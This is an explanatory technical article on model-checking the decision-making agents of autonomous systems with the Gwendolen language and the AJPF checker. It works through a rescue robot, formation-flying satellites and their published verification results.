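# Model-checking the decision-making agent of an autonomous system: Gwendolen, MCAPL and AJPF

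## Why check only the part that decides

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, often for long periods. Common examples are satellites, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and search robots. Many of them combine two kinds of software. Control software keeps a satellite on its path or a car at its speed by repeatedly measuring and correcting. Decision-making software handles larger and rarer choices, such as where to go, whether to overtake and what to do when a part fails. A group led from the University of Liverpool checks the decision-making software separately. The group writes it as its own program with explicit beliefs and goals, then uses a computer to explore every run of that program and test each one against a stated requirement. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) is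 the main statement of the method and tries it on a search robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for the Verifiable Autonomy project from 2014 to 2018 to take this work further. Liverpool led it, with control engineers from the University of Sheffield and roboticists from the University of the West of England, whose task, according to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* page, was to build robots that can behave ethically. The project did not create the method. On its page for the project the University of Liverpool gives as the first aim to find verification routes beyond the agent model-checking approach "we have already developed". (Michael Fisher, who led the Liverpool side, gives 2018 as the closing year in his list of *Projects* at the University of Liverpool; the grant list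 on his University of Liverpool staff page, *Michael Fisher*, runs to March 2019.)

Two earlier projects, also funded by the EPSRC, laid the groundwork. Model Checking Agent Programming Languages ran from 2006 to 2009. According to UKRI's *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* record, it aimed to build a common Java layer for several agent languages and extend an existing Java model checker to handle them. In Engineering Autonomous Space Software, which ran from December 2008 to May 2012, Liverpool and the University of Southampton aimed to put such agents in charge of satellites. The 2014 paper acknowledges only two grants, EP/F037201 and EP/F037570, and the University of Liverpool's *Engineering Autonomous Space Software* page lists both under the space project. The journal received the paper in September 2013, a year before Verifiable Autonomy began.

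### Agents, runs and properties

A BDI agent, or rational agent, is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is acting on). A belief is an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be incomplete or wrong. In an example from *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, so it adopts the goal of going to the shop. Because the program represents the belief and the goal explicitly, an engineer can look up why the agent set off. Neural networks can also act autonomously, but it is much harder to find out why they chose an action.

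Model checking tests a logical property against every possible run of a finite model of a system, whereas ordinary testing tries only some runs. Given a model of the traffic lights at a junction, a model checker can establish that no sequence of events turns both directions green. If a run breaks the property, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample. Program model checking checks the runs of the actual program instead of a separate model of it. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, uses a modified virtual machine that can go back to a choice and take the other branch, so where a program tosses a coin, it follows both heads and tails. Checking a program is slower than checking a model because a real program takes many more small steps. The group's agent language, Gwendolen, runs on Java, and its checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder to BDI agents.

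The properties are written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so □¬collision means that a collision never happens. ◊ means "eventually", so ◊docked means that the spacecraft docks at some point. For agents, the group adds further operators. The most important is B, for belief, so B broken means that the agent believes its thruster is broken.

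### One pressure reading, from sensor to valve

*Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) divides a satellite's software into four parts, called engines. The physical engine holds the feedback controllers and the links to the hardware. The continuous engine does long numerical calculations, such as working out a new path. The reasoning engine is the BDI agent. The abstraction engine sits between the reasoning engine and the other two. It turns continuous sensor data into the discrete beliefs that the agent reasons with, and turns the agent's requests into commands.

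The satellite has thrusters in three directions, x, y and z, each with two fuel lines. Suppose that one of the x thruster's lines ruptures. The physical engine sends out the label "xthruster1", followed by numbers for pressure, voltage and current. The abstraction engine rewrites this as a general statement about a thruster, so that one rule can cover them all, and compares the output pressure with a threshold of 1. Because the pressure is below the threshold, the abstraction engine adds "x thruster broken" to a set of shared beliefs. The reasoning engine can read these beliefs but does not receive the pressure reading.

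When the new belief arrives, the reasoning engine selects a plan. If the thruster is still on its first fuel line, the plan is to request a change of line. The abstraction engine turns that request into valve settings for the physical engine, records that the second line is now in use, and deletes the belief that the thruster is broken. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores that belief. If the thruster is already on its second line, the agent switches to a spare thruster in the 2010 design and abandons the manoeuvre in the 2014 version. The continuous engine is used only if the leak has pushed the satellite out of position. It then calculates a route back, and the reasoning engine receives a name for the resulting plan, which it passes on without processing the plan's contents.

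The reasoning engine learns about the world only through shared beliefs and messages from other agents, and an engineer can list the possible shared beliefs by reading the abstraction engine's code. This makes it practical to check the reasoning engine alone. The process that turns sensor readings into beliefs also has weak points. The "broken" belief depends on a threshold and a pressure sensor, and the abstraction engine withdraws it before any reading has confirmed the repair.

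### The case for separation

The established alternative is to describe the whole system at once. A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous physical control. A hybrid automaton is a single model of such a system, made up of discrete states, each with equations for how the continuous quantities change. A thermostat is a small example. In the state "heating on", the temperature rises according to one equation. A condition attached to the state forces a switch at, say, 22 degrees to the state "heating off", where a different equation applies. To check a hybrid automaton, an engineer first joins it to a model of the surrounding world, which is also a hybrid automaton. A checking tool then takes the possible starting values in one state, computes a region containing every value that the quantities can reach there, passes the exit values to the next state, and continues until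 it has covered the whole system.

Dennis and colleagues find four drawbacks to this approach for software that does complicated reasoning. One is that the model is hard to split into parts. The region for a state depends on the system's values when it enters that state, and those values depend on the previous state, so an engineer usually can't check only the decision-making states. A change in one place may mean checking everything again.

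Another problem is decidability, since a procedure guaranteed to finish with an answer exists only for restricted classes of hybrid automata. The tools mostly work on linear hybrid automata, whose conditions must be sets of linear inequalities that all hold at once. A decision rule with an "or" in it doesn't fit that form, so the modeller has to write one decision as a chain of transitions. These chains worsen the third drawback, which is slow checking. Their extra states all have the same physics, and the tool then splits each of them again by region, so checking slows down badly as the discrete states multiply. Lastly, the result applies to a model. Programmers don't write flight software as hybrid automata, and a regulator faced with a new kind of decision-maker has reason to ask for evidence about the code that will run.

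The group's own evidence on scaling is narrower than its 2014 paper suggests. *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Autonomous Control Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) compares two programs for a satellite's response to thruster failure, one written as a BDI agent and the other as a finite state machine in Matlab's Stateflow package. With spare thrusters added, up to five in one direction, the agent program needed seven more lines of code for each new thruster, while the state machine grew exponentially. The 2014 paper cites this as evidence about hybrid automata, but the state machine selected controllers and had no equations inside its states. The experiment also measured program size rather than the time a checker needs, so it gives a decent reason to write the decision-maker as an agent but much less guidance on how to check one.

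The argument also depends on checking the rest of the system by other means. Control engineers analyse feedback controllers with well-developed mathematics and test them in simulation and on hardware. In many of the cases that interest Dennis and colleagues, the engineers already trust the control system, and the decision-maker is the new and doubtful component.

Checking only the agent also assumes that its choices are discrete. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that an agent rarely, if ever, bases a choice directly on a sensor's exact value. It waits to be told that the value has crossed a threshold, which is either true or false. The fuel-pressure example has this form, so the agent's choices form a discrete space that a model checker can search. The assumption would be weaker for a system that trades off continuous quantities, such as a car choosing between a slightly smaller gap and slightly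 sharper braking.

In a talk titled *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) gave the example of an agent replacing an aircraft's human pilot. An autopilot can hold a path and a height and plan a route around obstacles, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. The agent takes over the pilot's decisions and leaves the autopilot in place. When regulators certify a piloted aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and they don't examine the pilot's choices further. They can examine an agent more closely because its intentions and choices are open to inspection. The natural question is then whether the agent makes good decisions given what it knows. A model checker can verify this only against rules that someone has written down. Fisher said that full equivalence between agent and pilot is clearly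 impossible to verify.

### What the hybrid tools can do

Hybrid-system researchers have worked on the same drawbacks, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. PHAVer, a model checker for linear hybrid automata, lets an engineer split a system into, for example, a physical process and its software controller, and then check each in full against a simplified stand-in for the other. The stand-in allows everything the real component can do and some things it can't. A property that holds with the stand-in therefore holds for the real system, though the tool may also reject a true property. Dennis and colleagues call this approach "substantially similar" to their own. It greatly weakens the objection that hybrid models cannot be divided, although the restriction to linear automata remains.

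KeYmaera is a theorem prover, so an engineer uses it to build a mathematical proof instead of searching through states. Proofs divide naturally into lemmas, the results are more general than a model checker's, and the conditions can be much richer than sets of inequalities. However, building the proofs takes time and skilled users. KeYmaera's input language, a small programming language for hybrid systems, is also so low-level that complex decision-making is cumbersome to write in it. Other researchers had compiled higher-level languages into hybrid automata, but as of 2014 nobody had done so for agent programs.

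A hybrid automaton also models time, which the separate check of the agent largely leaves out. That check could therefore miss an agent choosing the right valve too late. For the satellite checks, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning is instantaneous and only actions take time, which they describe as a simplification. Verifiable Autonomy later listed real-time properties among its aims. When a choice's safety depends on a fraction of a second, the separate check must be combined with a timing analysis.

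The main reason to check the agent separately is that the check runs on the program that will make the decisions, written in a language that can express complicated decisions briefly. Neither PHAVer nor KeYmaera offers this for an agent program. Dennis and colleagues present agent checking and hybrid-system analysis as complements, which seems right. Analysts of hybrid systems often study the physics by replacing the decision-making with an arbitrary choice among its outcomes. Agent checking verifies the decisions, using arbitrary inputs in place of the physics.

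### From facts to beliefs

If the model leaves out the physical world, it can't be used to check properties of that world. The usual safety property, □¬bad, means that nothing bad ever happens, and testing it requires a model of the world in which bad things could happen. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B(¬bad), which concerns only the agent's internal state. Similarly, they replace ◊good with ◊B(good), which means that the agent eventually believes something good has happened.

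They explain □B(¬bad) as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Strictly, that describes another formula, □¬B(bad). An agent that has no opinion can satisfy the second formula but not the first. For example, suppose a satellite's pressure sensors have been disconnected since launch, and "bad" means that a thruster is broken. The agent's belief store has no entry that the thruster is broken, and none that it is sound.

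| What the agent believes about the thruster | B(¬broken) | ¬B(broken) |
|---|---|---|
| that it is not broken | true | true |
| nothing either way | false | true |
| that it is broken | false | false |

The disconnected agent satisfies □¬B(broken) on every run but fails □B(¬broken) at the first step. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, □B(¬broken), the formula that Dennis and colleagues print, implies □¬B(broken), the one they describe. The reverse does not hold, because an agent that never has a belief about "broken" either way satisfies only □¬B(broken).

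AJPF's property language allows B only in front of a single atomic statement, so an engineer can write ¬B(broken) but not B(¬broken). To get the stronger guarantee that B(¬broken) would give, the engineer has to define a positive belief, such as "safe", and require the agent to hold it. The cruise-control check does this by requiring that the car accelerate only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, so a car that accelerated with no belief either way would fail.

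Fisher, Dennis and Webster also state the rule that an agent never intends to pursue a goal if it believes that achieving it would eventually lead to something bad. This comes closer than either formula to the idea of a deliberately bad choice. But AJPF's language, as the 2014 paper defines it, cannot express the rule in that form, because the rule puts a conditional inside the belief operator.

### An agent with false beliefs

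An agent can pass every check of this kind and still cause harm, because its beliefs may be false. If the pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the agent never learns of the leak and keeps making choices that would be sensible if the satellite were not leaking.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for this restriction. First, nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so a guarantee about effects is only as good as the approximations behind it, which are easy to forget. Second, people judge one another in a similar way. They consider a person to be behaving safely if that person takes the available information into account and competently makes the safest choice they can see. The check therefore distinguishes an agent that causes danger by accident from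 one that knew of the danger and went ahead. The 2013 preprint of the main paper described ruling out the deliberate case as "the most crucial aspect" of verifying such decisions, while the published version described it as one of the most crucial.

A claim about effects then needs separate results about sensors and control. For the leaking thruster, with A meaning that the agent performs an action, the pieces would fit together like this:

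- Sensors: □(broken → ◊B broken). Whenever the thruster breaks, the agent eventually believes that it has.
- Agent: □(B broken → ◊A change_line). Whenever the agent believes this, it eventually requests the other fuel line.
- Control: □(A change_line → ◊¬broken). Whenever the agent makes that request, the thruster eventually works again.

Together they give □(broken → ◊¬broken), which means that every breakage in the satellite itself is eventually repaired. Model checking the agent can establish only the middle one, and only while a spare fuel line remains. The result also depends on the other two, which remain explicit environmental assumptions about the sensors and motors until someone establishes them by other means.

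The reply correctly describes what the check covers, but how reassuring it is depends on where the danger lies. If the sensors are good and the engineers trust the controllers, the agent's choices are the main thing left in doubt. For a car in traffic, a good share of the danger comes from failing to see something, and the claim about the agent may well be easier to prove than those about the sensors and controllers. The comparison with a pilot is also limited, because a pilot who sees two instruments disagree can start to distrust one of them, while an agent can do that only if its programmers have given it a belief to represent the doubt and a plan for responding to it.

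## Writing an agent in Gwendolen and checking it with AJPF

The smallest program that Dennis and colleagues check controls a robot looking for a person buried in a collapsed building. They model the site as a three-by-three grid with the person somewhere on it. The robot moves from square to square, and its sensors detect the person only when both are in the same square. Its goal is to reach a state in which it can leave, having either found the person or established that the whole area is empty. Dennis and colleagues wrote the program to illustrate their method, so it is short enough to follow from source code to proof.

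The program is written in Gwendolen. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen* (2008), presented the language as a way to test the group's tools and said it was "not intended for use as an actual programming language". The tools were meant for established agent languages, and Gwendolen would supply default behaviour for them. In practice, the group used Gwendolen for most of the agents it checked. Dennis teaches the language in nine tutorials in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (2024). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still gives it as the example of an agent language whose programs a model checker can check exhaustively.

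### The robot's program

A Gwendolen program consists mainly of beliefs, goals and plans. Every plan has the form

`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. The body is a list of steps, which can be actions in the outside world or changes to the agent's own beliefs and goals. Here are three of the robot's plans, in the notation of the 2024 manual:

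```
+!leave [achieve] : {~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y)}
    <- +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y);

+!leave [achieve] : {B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y),
                     ~B area_empty, B unchecked(X1,Y1)}
    <- +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1);

+!leave [achieve] : {B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y)}
    <- +found;
```

A plus sign adds something, a minus sign removes it, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal. Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in from the robot's beliefs. The top plan starts the search when the robot has no belief about where it is. The robot chooses an unchecked square, records that it is there and moves. The middle plan applies when the robot sees nobody in its current square and has other squares left to check. It marks the square as empty and goes to another. The bottom plan records that the robot has found the person. This new belief triggers a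 further plan, which sends the person's position to a second robot that lifts rubble.

The guards use two belief rules, which let the robot work out new beliefs from those it has:

```
area_empty :- ~(square(X,Y), ~empty(X,Y));
unchecked(X,Y) :- square(X,Y), ~at(X,Y), ~empty(X,Y), ~human(X,Y);
```

The `area_empty` rule makes the robot believe that the area is empty if it believes that each square is empty.

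The symbol `~` means "does not believe", while Dennis and Farwer write `¬` for "believes not", the same distinction as with the broken thruster. On the grid, `~B human(1,1)` is true before the robot visits the middle square and stays true if the robot finds no one there. A program that relied on `~B human` alone could not distinguish searched squares from unsearched ones, so the robot adds the positive belief `empty(1,1)` when it moves on.

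The label `[achieve]` turns these plans into a search. When a plan for an achieve goal finishes, the interpreter checks whether the agent believes that the goal holds, and if not, it looks for a plan again. Each plan deals with one square, so the robot carries on until it believes `leave`. Gwendolen also has perform goals, which the interpreter drops after running a plan once. With a perform goal, the robot would stop at its first square.

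### One turn of the reasoning cycle

An intention in Gwendolen is a stack of steps still to do, each stored with the event that prompted it. The interpreter works through the agent's intentions by repeating a cycle of six stages. Suppose that the robot has just adopted the goal `leave` and has not yet moved:

1. Select an intention. The robot has only one, which is to achieve `leave`.
2. Find the applicable plans. The robot has no belief about its position and every square is unchecked, so only the top plan's guard holds.
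3. Pick a plan. By default the interpreter takes the first on its list.
4. Execute the top step. The robot adds the belief `at(0,0)`. The next step, `move_to(0,0)`, stays on the stack for a later cycle.
5. Perceive. The interpreter collects the current percepts from the environment and compares them with the robot's beliefs.
6. Read messages. There are none, and the cycle starts again.

A percept becomes a belief in two steps. If the sensors report a person, the perception stage creates an intention to add that belief, and a later cycle carries it out. Dennis and Farwer chose this arrangement so that a program could, for example, take the reliability of the information into account first.

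This delay can cause errors that programmers don't expect. In one of Dennis's tutorials, a robot that clears rubble has checked its last square and picked up a piece, but the belief that it is holding the rubble is still waiting in an intention. The interpreter looks for a plan before that belief is added and finds none. The manual's remedy is a "wait for" step, such as `*checked(X,Y)`, which suspends an intention until the agent has the named belief.

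### Stating what the robot should do

AJPF's property specification language (PSL) combines the temporal operators □ and ◊ with five operators for agents and their environment. With s standing for the search robot, their meanings are:

| Formula | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| B(s, f) | f is among the robot's beliefs or follows from them by its belief rules |
| G(s, f) | f is one of the robot's goals |
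| I(s, f) | f is one of the robot's goals and the robot has selected a plan for it |
| A(s, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and the robot took it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

A(s, move_to(0,1)) becomes true when the robot makes that move and stays true only until any agent next changes the environment. In the 2008 version, it stayed true for the rest of the run. The 2024 manual adds an operator for an action the agent intends to take, meaning one waiting in an intention.

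Dennis, Fisher, Webster and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, explain that AJPF evaluates B with the same code that decides whether a plan's guard holds, so "believes" means the same in the property as in the program. They deliberately left out beliefs about beliefs, so an engineer cannot write a property saying that the search robot believes that the lifting robot believes something.

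Dennis and colleagues checked two properties of the search robot. One concerns leaving:

□(B(s, can_leave) → (B(s, found) ∨ B(s, area_empty)))

In words, whenever the robot believes that it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. (The program calls this belief `leave`, and the property calls it `can_leave`.) A robot that never moved would satisfy this property, so the other one requires progress:

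□¬B(s, human) → (◊B(s, at(0,0)) ∧ ◊B(s, at(0,1)) ∧ … ∧ ◊B(s, at(2,2)))

If the robot never believes that it sees the person, then for each of the nine squares, it believes at some point that it is in that square. The PSL cannot express "for every square", so the formula lists all nine.

In the 2013 preprint, the □ in the full version applies to the whole formula instead of just its left-hand side. As printed, the formula would require the robot to visit all nine squares whenever it does not currently see the person, and a robot that found the person in its second square would fail. The preprint's explanation in words and its later proof both fit the version above, so the bracket is presumably misplaced.

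### How AJPF explores the runs

Before these tools existed, members of the group had checked programs in the agent language AgentSpeak by translating them into the input language of an existing model checker. Each new agent language would have needed its own translation, which was tedious and easy to get wrong. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a Java toolkit, avoids this by providing ready-made versions of what BDI languages have in common, including belief stores, plans, intentions and rules for building a reasoning cycle. The group used it to write an interpreter for the agent language SAAPL in about a week and one for GOAL in about two.

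During a check, a Gwendolen interpreter built with the AIL runs the robot's program, and Java PathFinder's virtual machine runs the interpreter. The open-source release of Java PathFinder no longer supported temporal logic, so the group had to write that part of AJPF.

AJPF looks for a run that breaks the property. It negates the property and turns the result into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that can accept or reject a run of unlimited length. This automaton accepts exactly the runs that break the original property. AJPF then alternates between letting the agent complete a reasoning cycle and moving the automaton forward according to the agent's new beliefs, goals and actions.

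The robot does not satisfy the property ◊B(s, found), which means that it eventually believes it has found the person. The automaton for the negation, that it never believes this, needs only one state, which loops back to itself as long as the robot lacks the belief `found`. If the robot acquires the belief, the automaton has no legal move, so nothing later in that run can violate the property and AJPF can abandon the branch. If the robot finishes its search without the belief, the automaton accepts the run and AJPF reports it as a counterexample.

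Gwendolen itself makes no random choices. A program with several agents can branch according to which agent acts next, but a lone robot's runs branch only where the environment could supply different information. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues wrote an environment that decides at random whether the robot sees a person. AJPF explores both answers. With a fixed route and one look per square, the runs look like this:

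```
square 1 -- sees a person --> found              run 1
   |
sees nobody
   |
square 2 -- sees a person --> found              run 2
   |
sees nobody
   :
square 9 -- sees a person --> found              run 9
   |
sees nobody --> area_empty --> leave             run 10
```

The robot sees the person in runs 1 to 9 of the diagram but not in run 10. AJPF follows one run to its end, returns to the last choice with an untried option, and continues from there until no untried options remain. The property about visiting all nine squares holds automatically when the robot sees the person, so only run 10 tests it. The real check has more branches than the diagram because the environment makes a new choice each time the interpreter requests percepts.

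The number of runs can grow very quickly, and AJPF contains this growth in two ways. One is state matching, in which Java PathFinder compares each state with those it has already reached and drops the branch if it finds a match, since everything that could follow is already covered. Suppose the robot could visit the squares in any order. There would be 362,880 complete routes, but the robot's future depends only on which square it is in and which others it has marked as empty, and there are 2,304 such combinations. For example, a robot that checks square 1 and then square 2 before going to square 3 ends up in the same state as one that checks 2 and then 1.

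State matching fails if the program stores something irrelevant that keeps changing, such as a counter of steps taken, because no two states are identical. Programmers can mark such data so that Java PathFinder ignores it when comparing states.

The other device is the atomic section, a stretch of code in which AJPF allows no backtracking. Java PathFinder would otherwise explore different orderings of low-level Java operations that make no difference to the agents. According to the 2011 paper, making the start-up phase atomic saved much time, because Java PathFinder had been repeating that phase with the agents in different orders.

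The result also depends on how often AJPF tests the property. By default, AJPF tests it after every reasoning cycle, and each step of a plan takes its own cycle. When the robot moves from an empty square, it deletes its old position in one cycle and adds the new one in the next. In between, it has no belief about where it is, so a property requiring it always to have one would fail. An engineer can set AJPF to record states only where the runs branch. This makes the model much smaller, but Dennis warns that the check may then skip the states that matter.

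### From the robot's beliefs to the person

The property about visiting every square does not guarantee that the robot moves. In each plan, the robot adds the belief that it is at the new square before it takes the action of moving there. If its motors are broken, the robot can stay where it is, acquire nine beliefs about its position one after another, and still satisfy the property on every run.

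The program could instead wait for a sensor to confirm each arrival, but AJPF could then prove less. For example, one version of the lifting robot keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. The random inputs allow a run in which that report never comes, so AJPF cannot establish that the robot eventually believes the person is free. Dennis and colleagues checked the weaker property that if the robot believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To prove the stronger property, they had to assume that a robot with this intention will eventually believe the rubble is clear.

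To show that the search robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three environmental assumptions:

- **Correct sensors.** The robot believes that it sees the person if, and only if, they are in the same square.
- **Correct movement.** The robot believes that it is in a square if, and only if, it is there.
- **A stationary person.** The person stays in one square of the grid throughout.

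They count the person as found when the robot is in the same square as the person and believes that it sees them. The proof supposes that the robot never believes that it sees the person. By the property that AJPF has checked, the robot then eventually believes that it is in each of the nine squares, including the person's. Because its movement is correct, it really is in the person's square when it believes that it is. The person is still there, so correct sensors make the robot believe that it sees them, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore believe at some time that it sees the person, and because its sensors are correct, it has found them. Dennis and colleagues also gave this argument to the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, which proved it automatically for the three-by-three grid.

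The movement assumption is slightly too strong for this program. The robot believes it is in the new square before it moves there, so its belief and its actual position briefly disagree even when the motors work perfectly. The proof still works if we assume only that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it eventually gets there.

If the person can move, the proof fails and the robot can miss them. Suppose the robot searches row by row, starting at (0,0), while the person is at (1,0). The robot sees nobody at (0,0), marks it as empty and continues to (0,1) and (0,2). While it is at (0,2), the person moves to (0,0) and stays there. The robot checks the other six squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. It has visited every square, and its sensors and motors have worked correctly throughout. The proof fails at the step where the robot reaches "the person's square", because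 the person has not stayed in one square for the whole search.

A robot that started its search again after failing to find the person would have a better chance. Dennis's manual includes such a robot, with a person who moves at random among three of the nine squares. The robot can still miss the person on every round, so checking all possible runs cannot establish that it eventually finds them. A separate probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of finding them as 1.

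## Choosing the inputs and reading the results: satellites and a cruise control

The search robot's environment supplies only one piece of information, whether the robot sees a person. Satellites and cars receive many more kinds of information, and someone has to decide which of them a check will include. Dennis and colleagues make this decision within a procedure of five steps:

1. Write the agent program and describe its inputs and outputs.
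2. Model check the agent in a coarse environment that supplies those inputs at random.
3. Add any available environmental assumptions, written as logical formulas, and derive further results from them.
4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
5. For a system of several agents, check each agent alone and combine the results by deduction.

The random environment in step 2 is meant to be an over-approximation that, like PHAVer's simplified stand-ins, allows everything the real one can do and more. If a property fails, the engineer has to decide whether the inputs in the counterexample could really occur.

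The two rescue robots are an example of step 5. AJPF proved that once the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually sends the lifter a message. This check took 18 seconds and covered 52 states, each combining a state of the program with a state of the property's automaton. AJPF also checked the version of the lifter that concludes the person is free because it has moved the rubble. It proved that after receiving such a message, this lifter eventually believes the person is free (28 states, 7 seconds). If every message arrives, the two results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. Checking the combined system directly covered 254 states and took 78 seconds, about three times as long as the two separate checks combined.

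### Reading off a satellite's inputs

The satellite program came from a project on agent control of satellites that fly in formation, and Dennis and colleagues did not write it with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where they added a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures at chosen points, and in a laboratory, where they moved physical model satellites off course by hand.

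The abstraction engine's code marks every addition or removal of a shared belief with a special symbol. To list the possible inputs, Dennis and colleagues looked for that symbol and found four kinds of belief:

| Shared belief | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `close_to(Pos)` | the satellite is close to position Pos | eight values, such as `left`, `middle` and `none` |
| `broken(X)` | thruster X is broken | thrusters x, y and z |
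| `thruster_bank_line(X,B,L)` | thruster X is using fuel line L in bank B | three thrusters with two lines each; the examples don't use the bank |
| `get_close_to(Pos,P)` | P is a plan for reaching Pos | the same eight values for Pos |

The continuous engine generates the plan's name, P, during the flight, so nobody can list the names in advance. Because the agent only passes the name on, a single placeholder, `plan`, can stand for all of them.

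Even this short list produces too many combinations. Ignoring the bank, there are 25 possible beliefs, and since each can be present or absent, they form more than 33 million sets. Most checks therefore include only a few of the beliefs. In the simplest check, the satellite moves to the middle of a line and no thruster fails. The only inputs are `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)`, which form four sets.

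During a check, a small program replaces the abstraction engine and everything beneath it. Each time the agent acts, this program picks a new set of beliefs at random, and AJPF explores every possible set. For example, if the agent requests a plan, AJPF explores runs in which the plan arrives and runs in which it doesn't. The inputs stay the same between actions, under the simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time.

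In the larger version of the system, a leader agent assigns positions to four satellites. The leader is purely software, so it has no sensors or abstraction engine, and all its inputs are messages. To list these messages, Dennis and colleagues looked for `send` instructions in the satellites' programs, and found that a satellite can report that it is holding its position or that it has aborted because of a thruster failure. They found the messages a satellite can receive in the same way. The leader can announce a formation, assign a position or tell a satellite to abandon the formation.

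### A theorem and its assumptions

One theorem about a single satellite covers a thruster that breaks and recovers. It has four assumptions:

- Planning succeeds: □(A(sat, query(get_close_to(middle, P))) → ◊B(sat, have_plan(middle, plan))). Whenever the satellite requests a plan for reaching the middle position, it eventually believes that it has one.
- The plan works: □(A(sat, perf(execute(plan))) → ◊B(sat, in_position(middle))). Whenever the satellite carries out the plan, it eventually believes that it is in position.
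- Changing fuel lines works: □(A(sat, perf(change_line(x))) → ◊¬B(sat, broken(x))). Whenever the satellite requests a change of line for the x thruster, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken.
- No break leads to an abort: □(B(sat, broken(x)) → □¬B(sat, aborted(thruster_failure))). Once the satellite believes that the x thruster is broken, it never believes that it has aborted because of a thruster failure.

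If all four hold, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position, written ◊B(sat, maintaining(middle)). To conclude that it is there, an engineer must also show that this belief is accurate.

The assumptions about planning, movement and fuel lines concern other parts of the satellite, and control engineers could try to establish them. Aborting, however, is the agent's own decision, although Dennis and colleagues also present the assumption about it as one about the environment. This assumption excludes every run in which the agent aborts after a break, even if it had no good reason to abort. An agent that aborted whenever a thruster broke could therefore pass this check. Ruling out such an agent would take another property, such as one requiring that the agent never abort while it believes it has an unused fuel line.

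An engineer can also drop an assumption and accept a weaker conclusion. With no thruster failures, and assuming only that plans work, AJPF proved that the satellite either eventually believes it is holding its position or never believes it has a plan.

The table gives a selection of the published results, all from a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor:

| Property | Inputs that vary | States | Time |
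|---|---|---|---|
| If planning succeeds and the plan works, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | closeness to the position, arrival of a plan | 33 | 12 s |
| Under the same assumptions, it either comes to believe this or believes that a thruster is broken | as above, plus failures and fuel lines for x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The theorem with four assumptions | as in the first row, plus failure and fuel line for x only | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
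| The satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes so | as in the first row, plus orders to form or abandon a line | 602 | 4 min 41 s |
| If all satellites respond, a leader that believes they form a square eventually believes they form a line | four satellites' reports that they are holding position | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

(In the 2013 preprint, Dennis and colleagues give slightly different figures for some checks, including 2,890 states and 7 minutes 19 seconds for the theorem with four assumptions.)

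The increase from 33 states to 16,609 comes mainly from the inputs. The simplest check has two optional beliefs, which give four possible sets, while the check with three unreliable thrusters has eight, which give 256. The larger check also proves little, since an agent that ignored a broken thruster would pass it. The theorem about repairs is more informative, but it needs extra assumptions for each thruster that can fail. With all three thrusters included, the property's automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time, so the published theorem applies only if the y and z thrusters keep working.

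The number of states does not determine how long a check takes. The leader's check took almost as long as the one with three unreliable thrusters, although it had a fifth as many states. Programs that rely heavily on belief rules, as the leader's does, take longer to produce each new state.

The leader's result assumes that each satellite, once it has its position, eventually reports that it is holding it. A separate check of a satellite supports this assumption by showing that, if planning succeeds and the plan works, the satellite eventually believes that it has sent the report. Reliable communication would then deliver it. But AJPF checked the satellite only for the middle of a line, so the other positions need their own checks. The checks of the group also leave out thruster failures to save time. The leader's program can change the formation if a satellite aborts, but no published result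 covers that response. The leader is programmed to make the change from square to line in the table even if no satellite aborts.

### The missing plans

The checks exposed gaps in the satellite's program that simulation and physical tests had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for some situations in which information changed very quickly. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when news arrived that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent believed was fixed broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for such cases, and the final program contains these two:

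```
+broken(X) : {B aborted(thruster_failure)}
    <- -fixed(X);

+broken(X) : {B repairable(X,Y), B fixed(X),
              ~B aborted(thruster_failure)}
    <- -fixed(X), +!abort(thruster_failure) [perform];
```

The top plan handles a failure that arrives after an abort. The agent deletes any belief that the thruster is fixed and does nothing else. The bottom plan handles the repeated failure by aborting.

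Tests missed these cases because the gremlin caused failures only at the points its programmers specified, so a test would reveal the gap only if someone had thought of that timing. AJPF tried a failure after every action, whether or not anyone considered it likely. These cases are the best evidence in the 2014 paper that the method finds real faults, although Dennis and colleagues don't estimate how often the faults would have occurred in flight.

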